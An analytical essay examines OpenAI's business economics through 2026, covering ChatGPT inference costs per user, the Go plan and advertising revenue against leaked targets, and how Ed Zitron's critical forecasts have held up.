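### Does the cost per user fall?

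The Azure figures allow a rough test of Zitron's claim that growth doesn't lower OpenAI's cost per user. In the third quarter of 2024, when ChatGPT had about 200 million weekly users, OpenAI spent $1.005 billion on Azure inference, or $5.03 per weekly user. A year later, the number of weekly users had more than tripled to about 700 million and OpenAI spent $3.648 billion, or $5.21 each, so the cost per user did not fall. This spending also covers API customers and probably some research, and it omits computing from other suppliers, so the similarity between the two per-user figures may be partly coincidence.

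Growth can still be profitable if each user brings in more than they cost to serve, even if that cost stays about the same as the number of users grows. Training is different because its cost per paying user falls as the number of paying users grows.

Zitron's critics usually point to falling costs over time rather than scale. The Argument put the cost of GPT-4-level ability at about a thousandth of what it was when GPT-4 came out. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the price of equal performance falls by a median factor of 50 each year.

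One of Zitron's two replies to this kind of argument, in August 2025, was that sellers set token prices, so a price cut may reflect competition rather than a lower cost. OpenAI had cut the price of its o3 model soon after a rival's launch, and he suspected competition was the reason. Discounts can distort comparisons. For example, a comment on *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek was temporarily selling one model at 75% off.

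His other reply was that people move on to more capable models. The newest models cost about as much per token as the ones they replaced, and reasoning uses many more tokens. If the price of a token falls to a tenth but an answer needs 20 times as many tokens, the answer costs twice as much. Zitron cited an estimate from a coding company's blog that applications' inference costs had grown about tenfold in two years. FutureSearch later found a similar pattern in OpenAI's API margins, which it had predicted would stay above 50% through 2025. The average margin did, because customers moved to cheaper, older models and enterprise deals, but the margin on the newest models did not.

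Both sides are partly right, because the same answer is getting cheaper to produce while the answers people receive are getting longer and more elaborate. Zitron was wrong to say flatly that the cost of inference had gone up, since that depends on which model a company runs and how long it lets the model reason. OpenAI makes those choices for free users. With GPT-5 it introduced a router, which picks a model for each request, and Zitron guessed that the router was partly meant to save money. OpenAI now gives free users unlimited everyday text chats, which suggests that a plain answer has become cheap enough to give away.

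## Whether the free audience can be made to pay

Zitron contrasted ChatGPT with Facebook and Google in October 2024, when ChatGPT had neither their low costs nor their advertising income. He granted that OpenAI could train models on what free users typed, but thought this was worth almost nothing compared with the cost of serving them. OpenAI has since tried to cover that cost with a cheaper plan and advertising.

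According to Willison's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI first tried the Go plan in India in August 2025, at ₹399 a month, and launched it in the US at $8 on 16 January 2026. On 9 February, OpenAI began showing ads to some US users of Go and the free tier. In an example from Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a user asks for recipe ideas and sees an ad for a grocery delivery service below the answer. In May, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced pilots in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

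OpenAI picks each ad to suit the current conversation and, where the country and the user's settings allow, the person's wider use of ChatGPT. Zitron's 2024 claim that frequent free users become less valuable over time is therefore no longer true of all of them. It depends on how much ad revenue each user brings in compared with what their use costs. Someone who asks about running shoes, hotels and accounting software gives OpenAI several chances to sell an ad, but someone who has ChatGPT rewrite a novel every evening probably still costs more than they bring in.

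### OpenAI's targets

OpenAI's ambitions have reached the public mostly through leaked projections. They date from different years and don't form a single plan.

| Target | For | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 122 million consumer subscribers | 2026 | more than 100 million, with business seats |
| 220 million paying users | 2030 | the same |
| $2.5 billion from advertising | first year of ads | annualized rate of $2 billion before the holidays, $3 billion after Cyber Monday |
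| More than $100 billion from advertising | 2030 | the same |
| $11.6 billion total revenue | 2025 | $13.07 billion |
| $100 billion total revenue | 2029 | about $35 billion projected for 2026 |

*OpenAI Plans on Marketing Its Way To Glory. Bonne Chance!* (Battelle, 2026) relays the target of 122 million from a report by The Information. OpenAI will almost certainly miss it. Even if business seats had stayed at February's 9 million, only about 91 million of the 100 million payers would be consumers, which is 31 million short of the target with four weeks left.

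The 2030 figure of 220 million paying consumers is within reach. If OpenAI now has between 67 million and 91 million, that number needs to grow by 25% to 35% a year. But revenue would depend on the price. At $20 a month, 220 million subscribers would bring in $53 billion a year, compared with $21 billion at $8 a month.

### Trading Plus for Go

A hundred Plus subscribers pay $2,000 a month, as much as 250 Go subscribers at $8 or 400 at $5. When an American moves from Plus down to Go, OpenAI loses $12 a month and needs one and a half new American Go subscribers, or more than two Indian ones, to replace it. Whether Go raises or lowers revenue therefore depends on whether it mainly attracts people who were paying nothing or people who were paying $20.

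OpenAI expected Plus to lose 80% of its subscribers and Go to gain 109 million, according to a report by The Information that Zitron quoted in April 2026. If Plus began the year with 40 million subscribers, which roughly fits the total of 122 million, it would lose 32 million of them and $640 million a month. The new Go subscribers would bring in $872 million a month at $8 each, but only $545 million at $5. Go's average price would have to be at least $5.87 to keep subscription revenue from falling, so OpenAI could more than double its subscribers and earn hardly any extra revenue.

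Go subscribers get less than Plus subscribers and also see ads, so subscription revenue alone doesn't show their effect on OpenAI's losses. Zitron predicted that new subscribers would deepen those losses. For that to be true of a free user who upgrades to Go, her computing would have to cost at least $5 to $8 a month more than before, when the average free user cost about 60 cents. Free users already have unlimited text chats, so the extra cost would have to come mostly from features such as images and file uploads, which OpenAI limits. His prediction looks wrong for the typical $8 subscriber but is more plausible for a heavy user paying $5.

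Zitron also expected subscribers to cancel when money was tight, and pointed out that Netflix lost a million customers in 2022 as the cost of living rose. Netflix's later history is more encouraging for OpenAI. It introduced a cheaper plan with advertising late that year and had more than 300 million subscribers two years later, though a crackdown on shared passwords also helped.

### What advertising brings in

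On 31 August 2026, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annualized rate of $1 billion (recent income scaled up to twelve months). Tens of thousands of advertisers in more than 40 countries were using the service. Most campaigns bid for clicks or for results such as sales, so there is no single list price. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The $2 billion is the safer annual estimate, because the higher rate came after one of the busiest shopping days of the year.

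If the rate rose steadily between these dates, ads will have brought in roughly $900 million by the end of 2026, well short of the $2.5 billion OpenAI wanted in the first year.

About 1.1 billion weekly users pay nothing. Advertising revenue of $2 billion a year comes to $1.80 for each of them, or 15 cents a month, about a quarter of what a free user cost to serve in 2025. The true figure is slightly lower, because some of the money comes from ads shown to Go subscribers. At the 2025 cost per user, OpenAI would need nearly $8 billion a year from advertising to pay for the computing of today's free audience. That is four times the rate before the holidays, but less than a tenth of the 2030 target. Free users could therefore stop being a burden in Zitron's sense even if OpenAI missed that target by a wide margin.

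Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI's Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, estimated that OpenAI would earn half a billion dollars in its first full year of advertising. He put Google's first year of AdWords at $169 million and Facebook's first year of News Feed ads at $80 million, both adjusted for inflation. If OpenAI then grew as fast as Google did over its first five years, it would fall $67 billion short of its $100 billion target.

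The first-year comparison makes OpenAI look better than it should, because ChatGPT started with a far larger audience. Facebook had fewer than 60 million users at the end of 2007, so its $80 million was more than a dollar per user. For ChatGPT, half a billion dollars from about a billion people is about 50 cents each. But a low figure per user leaves more room to grow, and OpenAI has shown ads in most countries for only a few months.

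OpenAI's room to grow in advertising depends partly on the competition. Battelle points out that companies spent less than 5% of their marketing budgets on digital media in 2001, compared with more than 70% now, so Google and Facebook grew as the market moved online. OpenAI has to win advertising money from them. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, take more than half of all digital advertising spending, and neither is weakening. Meta's revenue grew by 30% in the first half of 2026.

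OpenAI would need about $42 a year from each free user to earn $100 billion from advertising in 2030, if it had the 2.6 billion weekly users it projected and 8.5% of them paid. Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, nearly all from advertising, came to about $57 for each of the roughly 3.5 billion people who used its apps daily. OpenAI would need almost three-quarters as much per person, though it counts its users weekly and they may visit much less often. A person asking which mattress to buy may be worth more to an advertiser than a person looking at photographs of friends, as Google's search business suggests, but most ChatGPT conversations aren't about buying anything.

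Advertisers have had mixed results so far. *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that several agencies complained on LinkedIn, days before OpenAI's announcement, that they weren't seeing results. OpenAI chose as its example an online shop that made three dollars in sales for every dollar it spent on ads, but a shop that keeps less than a third of the price as profit before ad costs would lose money at that rate. If there were at least 20,000 advertisers in August, they were spending an average of at most $50,000 a year each, which fits Zitron's point that companies give new platforms small experimental budgets.

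### Where the users are

The audience is growing fastest where each person is worth least to advertisers. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the US and Canada and about $5.50 in Asia and the Pacific, according to Meta's results. Friar's figure is that 85% of ChatGPT's users are outside the US, which matters for advertising as well as subscriptions. If an American user were worth 12 times as much to advertisers as a user elsewhere, the 15% of users in the US would bring in about two-thirds of the advertising money.

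That share will have to fall if the audience reaches 2.6 billion, because 15 per cent of 2.6 billion is 390 million, more than the population of the US. Most new users will have to come from other countries, and the average value of a user will fall unless advertising there becomes much more lucrative. OpenAI reported that advertisers outside the US supplied a growing share of revenue, but gave no figure.

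Growth isn't guaranteed in rich countries either. Deutsche Bank's data from October 2025 showed that European consumers' spending on ChatGPT had stopped growing. But OpenAI had not yet launched Go worldwide, and total subscriptions kept rising afterwards, so the data are better evidence of a limit on what Europeans will pay for the older plans than of a limit on ChatGPT's overall growth.

More recent evidence is worse for OpenAI. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed a poor reception for the GPT-6.2 model. *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026) relays that both consumers and businesses had spent less than expected. ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users over roughly the same period. Two months is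 a short time, and new users may start paying later, but so far a much larger audience has not brought in noticeably more money.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has told staff to stop treating user numbers as the most important measure. 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that his December memo called weekly users a proxy that was still a step away from revenue. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, reports that the new measure is "time-discounted revenue", which counts expected income for less the later it arrives. Brockman was preparing OpenAI for a stock market listing, and the company still plans to enlarge its audience. Even so, he now agrees with Zitron that audience size is a poor measure of the business.

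### Zitron's forecasts

In 2024 Zitron asked how OpenAI could get from 10 million Plus subscribers to 20 million or 40 million. By July 2025, before the Go plan existed, OpenAI had 35 million people on Plus or Pro, and by February 2026 it had 50 million consumer subscribers across all plans. Zitron had also calculated that OpenAI would need about 18 million more Plus subscribers, at a price of $22, to meet its 2025 revenue target, but it added more than that without raising the price.

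Zitron called OpenAI's revenue targets of $11.6 billion for 2025 and $100 billion for 2029 so egregious that he was surprised it wasn't a financial crime to say them out loud. OpenAI beat the 2025 target by 13%. If its 2026 revenue comes to $35 billion, it will need to grow by about 42% a year to reach the 2029 target, far more slowly than it grew in 2025 or 2026. It may well get there, but businesses now supply more than half of its revenue, so reaching the target would be weak evidence that the free audience pays.

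Zitron's forecast of costs held up much better. He estimated that OpenAI spent $2.35 for every dollar it earned and would need to spend more than $27 billion to reach $11.6 billion in revenue. In 2025 it spent $34 billion to earn $13.07 billion, or $2.60 per dollar. The audited figure for 2024 was $3.37, so the ratio was improving, but from a worse starting point than he had thought.

In August 2025, Zitron did not expect the share of ChatGPT users who pay to change soon. He was wrong: counting business seats in both figures, it rose from 5.7% of weekly users that summer to 8.3% in December 2026. But the cheaper Go plan probably accounts for much of the rise, so the new rate doesn't show that many more people think ChatGPT is worth $20 a month.

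In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu (2026) judged Zitron wrong on roughly everything. One of Luu's examples is OpenAI's revenue forecast, which the company had met so far. That is fair for 2025, but the larger part of the forecast is still unsettled. Luu also cites Zitron's remark that Google's chief executive should be fired for aiming for 500 million users of its Gemini chatbot, which later reached 750 million. Zitron has now underestimated the growth of two chatbots without expressing doubt either time.

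Luu's overall verdict deserves more caution than these examples. He asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to, so the sample isn't random, and he warns that his review almost certainly contains errors. He left out predictions he considered nearly certain to come true, including one that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. That is reasonable, because we learn little about a forecaster's skill from easy predictions, but it lowers Zitron's score. He also treats Zitron's insults as stated probabilities of 99.9999% or more, which is a strange way to read a polemicist.

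### Is the revenue real?

Zitron has also questioned whether OpenAI earns as much as the press reports. Documents he obtained in November 2025 showed that Microsoft, which was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, received $493.8 million for 2024 and $865.8 million for the first nine months of 2025. If those payments were the full 20%, OpenAI's revenue for those periods was only $2.47 billion and $4.33 billion.

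The audited accounts resolve most of this. They show revenue of $3.70 billion for 2024, which matches the press reports. They also show $13.07 billion for 2025, and if only $4.33 billion of that had come in the first nine months, OpenAI would have had to earn almost $9 billion in the last three. The payments were probably net of money that Microsoft owed OpenAI for selling OpenAI's models. In 2024 Zitron cited a Bloomberg report that put this income at around $200 million a year. Twenty per cent of $3.70 billion is $740 million, and subtracting $200 million leaves $540 million, not far from the leaked figure.

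His suspicion of annualized revenue is more reasonable. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* gave OpenAI's revenue for 2025 as $20 billion, one and a half times the audited figure, probably because it mistook a rate from the end of the year for the year's total. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI calculates annualized revenue by adding income from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini (2026) for *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The $50 billion figure is partly a forecast, which doesn't make it false but does mean that it isn't directly comparable with a year's accounts.

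Zitron remained just as critical of OpenAI in 2026, and in August he published a newsletter called *What Happens If OpenAI Dies?* But he has become less willing to put dates on his predictions. Luu quotes him as having realized that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", and found fewer dated predictions after that.

Timing matters a great deal to his argument because he concedes that advertising might eventually work. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and, according to a person familiar with its finances, has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If it can spend all of that, the money would last almost three years at the current rate, even without the $20 billion funding round it is struggling to complete. Advertising revenue that doubled every year from $2 billion would reach $8 billion in two years. That would cover computing for today's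 free users at 2025 costs, but not research and development, which took up more than half of OpenAI's spending in 2025.
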